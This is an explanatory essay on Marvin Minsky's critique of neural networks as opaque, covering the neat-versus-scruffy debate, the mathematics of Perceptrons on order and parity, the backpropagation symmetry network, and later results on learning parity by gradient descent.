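# Marvin Minsky's criticism of neural networks as opaque, and the attempts to answer it

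## What Minsky meant by neat, scruffy and connectionist

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI) and spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he reviewed the weaknesses of neural networks and called opacity the most serious. A network stores what it has learned in its numerical coefficients, where nothing outside the network can access it. Researchers have since tried to answer this criticism in several ways, including reading out what trained networks contain and giving networks a separate store of knowledge that people can inspect.

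In the 1990 essay, Minsky wants more scruffiness, and part of his case against networks is that they are too uniform. So he was not criticizing networks for being scruffy, and he did not prefer tidy logical programs to them.

### Networks and symbols

"Connectionist network" is the older name for a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by numerical weights and learns by changing those weights. Minsky described the usual unit as having one part that "adds up evidence" and another that "makes a decision" by comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose a single unit has to recognize apples from three inputs, which record whether an object is red, whether it is round and whether it has a stalk, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the unit outputs 1 when the total reaches 1. A red apple scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, so the unit outputs 1. A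 green apple scores only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the unit wrongly outputs 0.

The simplest learning rule corrects a mistake by changing the weights of the inputs that were on, raising them if the output should have been 1 and lowering them if it should have been 0. With changes of 0.2, correcting the mistake on the green apple raises the weight on "round" to 0.7 and the weight on "stalk" to 0.5, so the green apple now scores 1.2. A red ball, which has no stalk, scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and is wrongly classified as an apple, so a second correction lowers "red" to 0.4 and "round" to 0.5. With "stalk" still at 0.5, the ball scores 0.9, the green apple exactly 1.0 and the red apple 1.4, and the unit classifies all three correctly.

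Color never changes the unit's answer, because "round" and "stalk" together reach the threshold with or without "red", and no other pair does. Yet the weight on "red" is 0.4, only slightly smaller than the other two, so someone who judged each input's importance by its weight would conclude that color matters nearly as much as the stalk. Anyone can check all eight combinations of three inputs by hand, but nobody can check every case that way for a current language model with billions of weights.

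Larger networks arrange their units in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. A smooth curve usually replaces the hard threshold, so that one can calculate how much the error would change if any given weight changed slightly. Training then changes each weight w by −η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error on the training examples and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the derivatives, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The arithmetic is the same throughout the network, and designers don't decide in advance what any particular unit in the middle will stand for.

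A symbolic system stores knowledge as discrete, named expressions and works on them by explicit rules. The knowledge in the apple unit would become the rule "IF it is round AND it has a stalk, THEN it is an apple". The program compares the description of an object with the IF part and, if they match exactly, records "apple". Another rule, "IF it is an apple, THEN it is edible", can then use that word to record "edible". A person or any other part of the program can read either rule.

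The weaknesses are just as easy to see. An apple that has lost its stalk matches no rule, and a cherry matches the rule for apples. The programmer can add a rule for small round things with stalks, but then a cherry matches both rules and the program needs a way to choose between them. Minsky observed that adding rules works well at first but later leads to trouble, because each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways.

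Networks can represent a concept locally or in a distributed way. In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept, say unit 1 for apple, unit 2 for cherry and unit 3 for brick. In a distributed representation, each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Apple might be the pattern (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), cherry (0.8, 0.1, 0.9) and brick (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The distance between apple and cherry is then about 0.24 and between apple and brick about 1.17, so whatever the network learns about apples tends to carry over to cherries and not to bricks. In the local representation, every pair is the same distance apart, √2. A distributed representation can also use fewer units, because ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts locally but have 1,024 different patterns between them. However, no single number in it represents "apple", and changing a weight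 that serves apples will usually disturb cherries too.

### From a learning machine to The Society of Mind

In the summer of 1951, Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a neural network at Harvard, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, or SNARC. Akst, in *Machine, Learning, 1951*, describes forty artificial neurons joined through a plugboard, in a machine about the size of a grand piano. A knob on each neuron set the probability that an incoming signal would produce an outgoing one. The wiring was random, and according to History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine*, a reward made the recently used pathways easier to use again. The machine simulated rats learning their way through a maze, with lights representing the rats. As it learned, electric clutches turned the forty knobs, whose positions were its only memory.

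His doctoral thesis, completed at Princeton in 1954, was a theory of such reinforcement networks and their relevance to the brain. He then moved away from them. He joined MIT in 1958, started its AI work with John McCarthy soon afterwards, and became a leading figure in symbolic AI. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems on what simple networks can and cannot compute. In 1974 he proposed frames, data structures that describe a typical situation and fill in default assumptions where details are missing.

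*The Society of Mind* (1986) belongs to neither tradition. Minsky pictured a mind as a great many small agents, each mindless on its own, with different jobs and different internal languages. He apologized in the book for not having found a tidy set of principles, but attributed this to the nature of the mind, whose power he thought came largely from the messy ways its agents connect. The 1990 essay refers to the book repeatedly and takes most of its recommendations from it.

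### Two temperaments at Yale

Roger Schank, who built programs for understanding ordinary language, seems to have introduced the labels "neat" and "scruffy" in the 1970s to contrast his approach with McCarthy's, which rested on formal logic. The argument between them did not concern neural networks. Schank's colleague at Yale, the psychologist Robert Abelson, used the labels in a 1981 address to the Cognitive Science Society. *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (Abelson, 1981) credits the distinction to an "unnamed but easily guessable" colleague, and describes neats as wanting things to be "orderly and predictable" and scruffies as wanting "the rough-and-tumble of life as it comes".

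Abelson saw the same division in art, politics and child-rearing, and hoped that cognitive science could unite the two temperaments. He thought it better to start scruffy and tidy up afterwards, because researchers who start from a formalism tend to study only what it can handle. He gave the example of anthropologists who had described kinship terms precisely by breaking them into components such as sex and generation. They hoped to extend this neat analysis to the rest of language and culture, but found that very little else in any language was ordered that way.

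The Yale programs, which Abelson called "quintessentially scruffy", relied on scripts. A script is a written-out sequence of familiar events, such as a restaurant meal, with its roles, props and goals, and a program can use it to fill in what a story leaves unsaid. Abelson admitted that a prankish programmer could write a script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and that nothing in some of these programs would prevent it. That criticism is fair, but the original scruffy programs, though untidy, were legible piece by piece, so anybody who opened the script could find the mistake.

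By the mid-1990s the words had been in use for so long that people in the field were no longer sure where they came from. In *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), a newsgroup discussion, Minsky said he thought the terms first appeared in Abelson's paper. Two other contributors pointed out that Abelson had credited Schank. One of them, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, remembered a split in the 1970s between Stanford and MIT, with exceptions at both. People at Stanford relied on logic and general-purpose methods, while the MIT group under Minsky and Papert held that no clean general method would work and that programs needed a lot of knowledge specific to their subject.

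All of these people were working with symbols, and neural networks were not part of their quarrel. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, argues that researchers used the labels to mark out the commitments behind their designs and to claim authority for some designs over others, and that this helped draw the boundaries of symbolic AI. When networks came back in the 1980s, they fitted neither label well. Sloman made this point in the 1996 thread, saying that researchers designed networks with neat mathematics but that their behavior on hard problems turned out scruffy and difficult to understand.

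The meaning also changed in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In its entry *neats vs. scruffies*, the neats want programs to reason as people report that they do, and the scruffies don't care about resemblance as long as the program works. That nearly reverses Abelson's usage, in which the scruffies were the ones who cared about how people actually think.

### What the 1990 essay asks for

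Minsky put both "neat" and "scruffy" in the title of the essay, though at least one history of the debate states that he never referred to them explicitly. In the text, he wrote that each "formally neat" kind of representation needs some "scruffier" machinery alongside it. The scruffy part would hold what he called heuristic connections, which are rough, fallible links between a piece of knowledge and what one might want to do with it.

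The title may have caused some of the later confusion. It lists three pairs, which a reader could line up with logical, symbolic and neat on one side and analogical, connectionist and scruffy on the other. The first half of the essay partly fits that reading, since Minsky suggests using connectionist machinery to make symbolic programs less rigid. But he then says that networks have "equally crippling limitations" and need help from symbolic architectures.

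Minsky objected to pure logic because a logical rule applies only to exactly what it mentions, not to things that merely resemble it. This does no harm in mathematics, because mathematicians define the world they work in. Elsewhere, he wrote, "for all X, P(X)" can only be shorthand for a much weaker claim, that assuming P about the things currently under consideration will probably help with certain goals if one combines it with suitable methods of inference.

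A neat notation can also hide a simple relationship. For instance, three expressions can be built from four statements, A, B, C and D. The first is "A or B or C or D". The second joins the six possible pairs with "or" (A and B, or A and C, and so on), and the third does the same with the four possible triples. Compared term by term, the expressions have almost nothing in common, but they are clearly related when written as "at least one of the four", "at least two" and "at least three". Minsky thought that the choice of representation decides which things a program can treat as similar, and that no choice suits every purpose. For example, two armchairs of the same shape are alike to someone who wants to sit down but quite different to someone who has to carry them upstairs.

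Minsky acknowledged that networks are good at recognizing patterns in incomplete or noisy input. He objected that their designers wanted as little built-in structure as possible, in the hope that one kind of network would serve for everything. Such a design still contains assumptions about similarity, but nobody has chosen them deliberately. A uniform network, with every part connected to every other, also has trouble doing two unrelated things at once. To keep them apart, it must divide into separate sections, each with only part of the resources, and if each job has sub-tasks, the sections must divide again. Without somewhere to store intermediate results, it also cannot interrupt one task, do another and return to the first. Minsky concluded that networks of this kind would be poor at parsing sentences or analyzing crowded scenes. Networks now do both very well, but with more structured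 architectures than the ones he was describing.

Minsky thought the faults of both the logicians and the network builders came from their ambition to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible. He recommended biology as a model instead, because a brain consists of thousands of specialized subsystems that evolution has accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Patrick Winston, who edited the volume, made the point in his introduction by saying that AI has no equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

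The system Minsky wanted would hold several representations of the same thing and switch among them. Hearing "Mary gave Jack the book", a person forms a picture of the scene, a sense of the physical movement, a script for giving, and assumptions about why Mary did it. If one line of thought gets stuck, the person can switch to another. Coordinating these representations requires managers, parts of the system that match methods to problems. When two rules conflict, as the apple and cherry rules did, Minsky suggested that a manager might set both aside and use a different body of knowledge, such as a record of what worked in similar cases. The managers would receive only summaries of what their subordinates do, since the full detail would overwhelm them. He expected future designers to work more like sculptors than programmers, choosing learning modules from a library and focusing mainly on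 how to connect them.

This is a persuasive argument against relying on a single method, but a thin plan for building anything, because Minsky reports no experiment and many of the mechanisms he names exist only as sketches in *The Society of Mind*. He acknowledged some of this, writing that the considerations in favor of loosely connected clumps of expertise suggest but do not prove that large systems can manage without full connection.

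### How deep learning became scruffy

For Minsky in 1990, a large uniform network was an example of excessive neatness. Thirty years later the same kind of system had become the standard example of scruffiness. Successive editions of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* show the change. In the first edition, in 1995, they noted that some people saw recent developments as a "victory of the neats". Their example was speech recognition, where researchers had dropped ad hoc techniques in favor of hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states linked by probabilities. Russell and Norvig said both approaches were important, and left open whether a new scruffy idea would disrupt the field. In the 2020 edition they replaced that remark with the suggestion that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers,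 "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

Hidden Markov models also learn numbers from data, and a table of their probabilities is hard to read. Russell and Norvig counted them as neat because they were based on a rigorous mathematical theory. By that standard, deep learning is scruffy if its practitioners adjust their systems until they work without being able to explain why. It would stop being scruffy if somebody supplied the theory, even if nobody could read the finished networks.

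The same issue led to a public quarrel in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper, and in the acceptance speech Rahimi compared current machine learning practice to alchemy. He said that systems built this way were entering healthcare and public debate, and that he would rather live in a society that built them on rigorous knowledge.

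Rahimi and Recht wrote a few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), that they had used "alchemy" to name a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. The rigor they wanted was "better empiricism" more than theorems. They meant controlled experiments of the kind a physicist would run, as opposed to "trying things until they work". One of their examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They said that it worked amazingly well and that nobody understood it. Another was the finding that changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers can send gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. They also withdrew an example they had shown on stage, because the failure came from a software bug that had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused the program to divide by zero.

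Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had helped keep neural network research going while it was unpopular. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison to alchemy insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because it had already led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods with better guarantees but worse results. He compared keeping to methods one can prove things about to looking for lost car keys under a street light when one knows they are somewhere else. In 2018 he told *Science* magazine, "It's not alchemy, it's engineering", and added that engineering is messy.

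The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that the methods needed more understanding and told Rahimi to work on it, while *An Addendum to Alchemy* states explicitly that nobody was asking the field to slow down. They disagreed about how much weight to give a method that works before anyone can explain it. Neither side was discussing the knowledge inside a trained network, which was Minsky's subject.

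### One word for different complaints

"Scruffy" in these arguments can refer to how researchers work. Rahimi and Recht were describing this kind of messiness, which better experiments would cure. Even if those experiments fully explained why batch normalization helps, a network trained with it would still hold its knowledge in the same unlabeled numbers. Conversely, researchers might discover what a particular unit responds to without any theory of why training put it there.

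"Scruffy" can also describe how a system is put together. A program that combines scripts, rules, pictures and learning modules has a messy architecture, however carefully its designers worked, and Minsky recommended this kind of scruffiness. A large neural network may take a lot of trial and error to develop and still have a very regular design, with the same few operations repeated from layer to layer.

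An unexplained result is a separate matter from the way researchers work, though people often confuse the two. The apple unit's learning rule is a single line of arithmetic and its architecture is very simple, yet its weights give a misleading impression of what it does. A 2021 column in Quanta Magazine moves within a few sentences from AI as a "black box", a complaint about finished systems, to the worry that scientists who rely on it are going back to alchemy, a complaint about scientists.

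Minsky's charge of opacity is about the finished system, not untidy research habits, so it would apply equally to a mathematically impeccable network. He connected opacity to architecture because he believed a uniform network that spreads its knowledge over all its weights will be harder to read than one with distinct parts, and will eventually learn less.

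## Perceptrons and the missing theory of what networks can learn

Minsky's first complaint about neural networks, long before he called them opaque, was that nobody had a theory of what they could learn. His target was the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1958. Perhaps a hundred groups later experimented with perceptrons and similar devices. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, called the results generally disappointing and the explanations inconclusive. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and making them bigger or running them longer rarely helped much.

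A perceptron's mechanism is easy to understand. It works like the unit that recognized apples, except that its inputs are the results of a fixed set of yes-or-no tests on a picture. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. Enthusiasts could cite a convergence theorem, which guarantees that training will eventually find weights that solve a task if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert replied that a machine trying every possible setting in turn would eventually find them too, so the guarantee was useless without an estimate of how long training would take. The theorem also does not help determine which tasks a perceptron can solve.

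They also suspected that when a perceptron succeeded, a small part of it was responsible, rather than activity distributed over the whole network. They had no experiment to support this, and it became testable only when researchers learned to trace circuits inside trained networks. They could, however, supply a mathematical account of the tasks.

### The order of a task

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had already defined the measure at the center of the book. They treated a picture X as a set of black points on a grid. A property ψ of pictures has order k if k is the smallest number for which there are tests φ, each depending on at most k points, with weights α and a threshold θ such that

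ψ(X) is true exactly when Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

Order therefore measures how many points a single test must involve when the test results are combined only by a weighted vote. Some properties of whole shapes have a low order. For example, a figure is convex if no pair of black points has a white point midway between them. Testing each pair involves only three points, so the order of convexity is at most 3.

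The smallest task that a perceptron of order 1 cannot do is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two points is black. Suppose a unit with weights α and β and threshold θ could do it. When both points are white, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so θ must be at least 0. When one point is black, the answer should be yes, so α and β must each be greater than θ. Then α + β is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative, so the unit wrongly answers yes when both points are black. Adding a test that depends on both points solves the problem, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise.

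In the parity problem, which extends the task to n points, a perceptron must decide whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity is n, so at least one test has to depend on every point in the picture. They worked with tests called masks, each of which is true when all the points in a certain set are black. Any other test is a weighted sum of masks on the same points. Rearranging the black points does not change their number, so averaging the weights over every possible rearrangement still gives a working perceptron, in which all masks of the same size have the same weight.

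A picture with m black points satisfies C(m, j) of the masks of size j, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m, a polynomial of degree j in m. If the largest mask covers K points, the total is a polynomial in m of degree at most K. The total must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times between m = 0 and m = n. A polynomial of degree K can cross a given level at most K times, so K must be at least n.

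The weights also grow quickly. For three points, the formula is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃, and in general a mask over j points gets the weight (−2)^(j−1). With twenty points there are 1,048,575 masks, and the largest weight has a magnitude of 524,288. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't avoid this doubling if it keeps a fixed margin between odd and even pictures. They also calculated that the weights would take about twice as much storage as a lookup table listing every picture with an even number of black points. The machine is this inefficient even though it is completely legible, with an obvious meaning for every mask and a one-line formula for all the weights.

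Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece also involves a version of "exclusive or". *Perceptrons* shows four long figures that differ only at their ends. A change at either end joins two separate pieces into one, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If each test covers only a small area, no test covers both ends, and the effects of the two changes on the total simply add up. A perceptron that accepts each change on its own must then wrongly accept the two together even more strongly. Letting tests use scattered points does not help much, because on a grid of 100 by 100 squares some tests would still have to use many hundreds of points each.

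Easy tasks can also combine into a hard one. Whether a picture has more black points in region A than in region C is a question of order 1, and so is the same question about regions B and C. But the order of the combined question, whether A and B each have more black points than C, grows without limit as the regions get larger. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, took results like this as a warning about machines that spread all their knowledge over one structure, since doing two jobs at once may be much harder for them than doing either alone. Minsky repeated the worry in a 1990 essay.

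### A second layer

All these proofs concern machines with a single layer of trainable weights. A second layer makes the combined task about the three regions trivial. One unit compares A with C, another compares B with C, and a third fires only when both the others do.

Parity also becomes manageable, and Minsky and Papert published the necessary formula in 1967. They noted in passing that one can build any function f of the number of black points from tests of the form "at least k points are black", by giving the k-th test the weight f(k) − f(k−1). For parity, the weights are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If five points are black, the first five tests pass and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number is odd. A sixth black point brings the total back to 0, for even.

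This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every test looks at all n points. But each test is itself a simple threshold unit whose input weights are all 1, so the formula describes a two-layer network that needs only n middle units, where the machine made of masks needed 2ⁿ − 1 tests. Minsky and Papert presented it as a fact about representing functions, not as a design for a learning machine, and at the time nobody had a good way to train the middle units, usually called hidden units. A network trained by backpropagation, with four inputs and four hidden units, later learned essentially the same arrangement after seeing each of the sixteen patterns 2,825 times, though it counted the inputs that were off instead of the ones that were on.

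### The symmetry network

The best-known demonstration of what hidden units could do was a network that recognizes mirror symmetry. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave it six inputs in a row, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output. The output unit should be on when the right half of the row mirrors the left half. A single input taken alone provides no evidence either way, so no weighted sum of the six can do the job. Training started from small random weights and took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible inputs. It ended with these weights:

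| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Second hidden unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row, positions that mirror each other have weights of the same size and opposite sign. The three sizes, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are close to the ratio 1:2:4. Both hidden units have a negative bias, a constant that keeps them off unless they receive enough input. The output unit has a positive bias and is on unless a hidden unit suppresses it.

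For the symmetric input 1 0 1 1 0 1, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the second also receives 0. Both stay off, so the output unit stays on, indicating a symmetric pattern. The input 1 0 0 0 1 0 also has one input on in each half, but their positions don't match. The first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8, comes on and switches the output off, while the second receives −17.8 and stays off. When the first hidden unit receives a negative total, the second comes on and switches the output off instead.

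The 1:2:4 ratio keeps the network from classifying asymmetric inputs like the second one as symmetric. If the weights were 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, that input would give a total of 1 − 1 = 0. With the ratio, each of the eight possible patterns on the left produces a different total, which only its mirror image on the right can cancel.

Rumelhart and colleagues explained all of this in the caption to a diagram, so people could understand at least one trained network in full. But training had covered every possible input, so the experiment did not test whether a network can learn symmetry from some cases and apply it to others. Their second example was a small test of whether a network can generalize to new cases. They trained a larger network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it got the remaining four right.

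### How the weights grow

With n pairs of inputs instead of three, the two-unit design needs weights of n different sizes. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two members of pair i, which can be −1, 0 or 1. The first hidden unit receives the sum of the products wᵢdᵢ, which must be zero only when every dᵢ is zero, so the 2ⁿ possible patterns on one side must all give different totals. The sizes 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1) satisfy this condition.

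The largest weight can be smaller than in that sequence. For four pairs, the weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give sixteen different totals, with a largest weight of 7 instead of 8. But the largest weight still grows exponentially with the number of pairs, however the weights are chosen. If the totals must differ by at least 1, then 2ⁿ totals span at least 2ⁿ − 1, and n weights of size W or less can span at most nW, so W must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. For 32 pairs, this lower limit is about 134 million, and the doubling sequence ends at about 2.1 billion.

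In the epilogue they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert treated this growth in the weights as proof that the network scaled badly. The arithmetic is right for a network with two hidden units, but a network with two hidden units for each pair avoids the growth. One has weights +1 and −1 and fires when only the left member of the pair is on, and the other has weights −1 and +1 and fires when only the right member is on. The output unit stays on unless a hidden unit fires. Every weight has a size of 1, however long the row. For 32 pairs this takes 64 hidden units, each connected to only 2 inputs, while the original design has 2 hidden units, each connected to all 64 inputs. Both designs have 128 connections from the inputs.

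Symmetry is an easy task by Minsky and Papert's measure, because its order is 2 for inputs of any length. The quantity xᵢ + xᵢ′ − 2xᵢxᵢ′ is 0 when the two members of a pair match and 1 when they don't. Its sum over all the pairs is therefore 0 only when the input is symmetric, so symmetry can be detected with tests that look at two points each. The enormous weights came from restricting the network to two hidden units.

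The kind of machine that stores the weights also matters. In 1969, Minsky and Papert warned that for some tasks on more than about twenty points, no simple analogue device could hold the whole range of weights. This was a serious objection to a machine like SNARC, with its motor-driven knobs. A digital computer can store a weight of 2³¹ in 32 bits, so when weights grow exponentially, the storage they need grows only in proportion to n. Rounding can still lose a small mismatch next to a large one, because the common 32-bit floating-point format keeps only 24 significant binary digits.

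The design with small weights was constructed by hand, so it shows that a good set of weights exists but does not prove that training would find it.

### Learning parity

Papert's reply to the new connectionists centered on learning time. He pointed out that a network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn "exclusive or", a task with four cases, and asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the number. The 2,232 repetitions were 558 passes through the four cases, and the count depended heavily on the settings. In other runs with eight hidden units, larger training steps cut the average from about 450 presentations to about 68. A theory of tasks alone would therefore not have explained Papert's figure.

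Minsky and Papert conjectured that learning parity would become intractable as the number of inputs grew, even for networks that could represent the answer. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a result that supports this conjecture for an important version of the problem, in which a network receives n bits and must compute the parity of an unknown subset of them. Each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets gives a different target. They proved that the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is almost the same for nearly all of these targets.

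Suppose the target h(x) is +1 or −1 and training reduces the average squared error of the network's output p(x). For any one weight, the gradient is proportional to the average of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the average of h(x)g(x) depends on the target. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and g cannot be strongly correlated with many of them at once. The squares of the average of h(x)g(x), summed over all 2ⁿ parities, equal exactly the average of g(x)². For a typical target, the square of the part of the gradient that could identify it is therefore only 1/2ⁿ of that average.

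With 30 bits, this is about one part in a billion. The gradient itself then differs between targets by about one part in 33,000, and sampling noise hides that difference unless each estimate uses something like a billion examples. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues, networks stopped doing better than chance at around 30 bits. A network that has found all but one of the relevant bits is still right only half the time, so there is no sign that it is close.

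The difficulty comes from learning by gradients, as nearly all modern networks do, rather than from the data. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and if the labels contain no errors, solving the equations recovers the subset from little more than n examples. The difficulty also depends on how many bits matter. When that number is small and fixed, there are far fewer candidate subsets, and ordinary training can succeed.

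Minsky and Papert's original task was the parity of all the points. That is a single known function, so an argument about vast numbers of possible targets doesn't apply to it. In work presented in 2025, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues found that whether gradient descent can learn this function depends on the starting weights. It learns the full parity efficiently if each weight starts at random at one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign, but fails if enough bell-curve noise is added to those values. The conjecture is therefore too strong as a general statement about parity, although the success depends on a rather special starting point.

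Intermediate steps help much more. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of an unknown subset in a reasonable time if training also provides the correct intermediate results. In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a simple transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. They split the task into a tree of two-bit parities. To find the parity of eight bits, for instance, the network combines them in four pairs, then combines the four results in two pairs, then combines the last two results. If training supplies the correct answer at every step, a single gradient update is enough. Without those answers, the network can still learn efficiently if it gets additional data for checking its own intermediate results.

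This works, roughly, because labeling the intermediate results makes the search smaller. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose eight bits out of thirty, and a network trained only on the final answer has to find the right choice all at once. If the six intermediate results are labeled too, the network only has to find which two items each result combines, and there are never more than 630 pairs to consider.

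The labels remove much of the problem's difficulty because they show which bits belong together. Minsky and Papert would hardly have objected, since they wrote in 1969 that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and a list of correct intermediate steps is that kind of structure. In these proofs, however, the structure comes from the training data and the network itself can remain fairly uniform, whereas Minsky had expected that somebody would have to build the structure into the machine.

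In 2023, Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz came closer to the theory of tasks that Papert wanted. They proposed a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new variables a network has to discover at the same time. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ looks more complicated but has a leap of 1, because the network can learn x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. They conjectured that when a target depends on only a few of n variables, training time grows roughly as n raised to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is 1, and they proved parts of this for simplified training. Unlike order, which depends on what a perceptron can represent, the leap depends on the steps by which a network learns. It applies to random inputs and simple targets, so it can't yet predict what a language model will learn from ordinary text.

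### Did the book stop research on networks?

Papert denied that he and Minsky had tried to kill neural network research with their 1969 book. In the familiar story, they proved that neural networks were a dead end, funding moved to symbolic AI, and the field lay dormant until backpropagation revived it. Papert retold this as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that they were partly motivated by annoyance at money and effort going into what he still considered misleading applications. But he wrote that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do, and that they had asked what networks are good for, not whether they are good. He blamed the AI community for wanting a single verdict on every kind of mechanism, and so treating an exact account of what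 networks could not do as a case against all of them.

The tone of the book makes this defense harder to accept. Its introduction dismisses most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Minsky and Papert also had an interest in where the money went, because the Advanced Research Projects Agency had partly paid for their 1967 paper. This is the Pentagon agency whose funds the two sisters fight over in Papert's fairy tale.

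In an article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that *Perceptrons* came to be read as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own authorities and ways of distributing resources. The meaning of the proofs was much less settled among the researchers directly involved. He also observed that people rewrote the official history after networks came back in the late 1980s. The mathematics supports his view that the theorems didn't settle the dispute by themselves, because a limit on networks with one layer of weights is not a reason to give up on networks with two.

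Some of the leading groups had already shifted to other work before *Perceptrons* came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University, which had built networks called Adaline and Madaline, turned to adaptive filters for signals in the mid-1960s after failing to find a good way to train more than one layer. By 1966, the team at the Stanford Research Institute that had built the MINOS learning machines was working on Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Both groups had run into the lack of a training method for hidden units without needing the book's theorems to reveal it.

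Minsky and Papert may have contributed to the field's decline before their book was published, since their main results on order and parity were in print in 1967 and their views were known earlier. But the book can't have caused researchers to leave several years before it appeared. It more probably gave people a respectable reason not to resume work in a field that was already shrinking.

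## Minsky's argument that opacity limits a network

*Perceptrons* dealt with what a network can represent and how long it takes to learn. In the 1990 essay, Minsky expected trouble even for a network that has learned its task well, because nothing else can get at its knowledge. He spent only a few paragraphs on this and ran three questions together: whether other parts of a system can use what the network has learned (access), whether people can work out how it reaches its answers (explanation), and whether opaque knowledge eventually stops a network from learning harder things (growth).

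Most of Minsky's passage on opacity concerns access and growth. He wrote very little about people's inability to explain neural networks, which is what calling them "black boxes" usually means today.

### From locked knowledge to slower learning

Minsky wrote that the knowledge in a network's coefficients "is not accessible outside that net". This is too strong as stated, because anything connected to a network can use its output. When the apple unit outputs a 1, a rule elsewhere can conclude that the object is edible. But the output doesn't show that color made no difference, and the rule can't use what the unit has learned about roundness to help recognize balls. To find out such things, another part of the system would have to feed the unit made-up objects and record the results. Minsky suspected that parts of the brain mostly deal with one another this way, by forming rough models of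 each other from outside.

He then claimed that the problem gets worse as representations become more distributed. For instance, the three-number patterns for apple and cherry have similar values in all three positions, but none of the numbers stands for "fruit". Another program could measure how close the patterns are, but it couldn't identify what apples and cherries have in common and reason about that.

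Minsky gave two reasons for thinking that this problem of access also limits a network's growth. The first is that "it is hard to assign credit for success". Before a system can improve, it has to identify which of its parts were responsible for a good or bad result. The apple unit had this difficulty on a small scale. Its starting weights amounted to the rule "red AND round", and the right repair was to replace "red" with "stalk". When the unit rejected the green apple, the learning rule raised the weights on both "round" and "stalk", because both inputs were on. This raised a red ball's score from 1.1 to 1.3, further above the threshold, and training corrected the problem only after the unit had made another mistake.

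Backpropagation assigns credit in one exact sense, since it calculates how the error would change if any single weight changed slightly, but it doesn't identify an idea that was at fault. When a network has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits, even this numerical credit nearly disappears. But on most practical tasks, small corrections add up over many examples, and Minsky gave no argument that they must stop adding up at some size.

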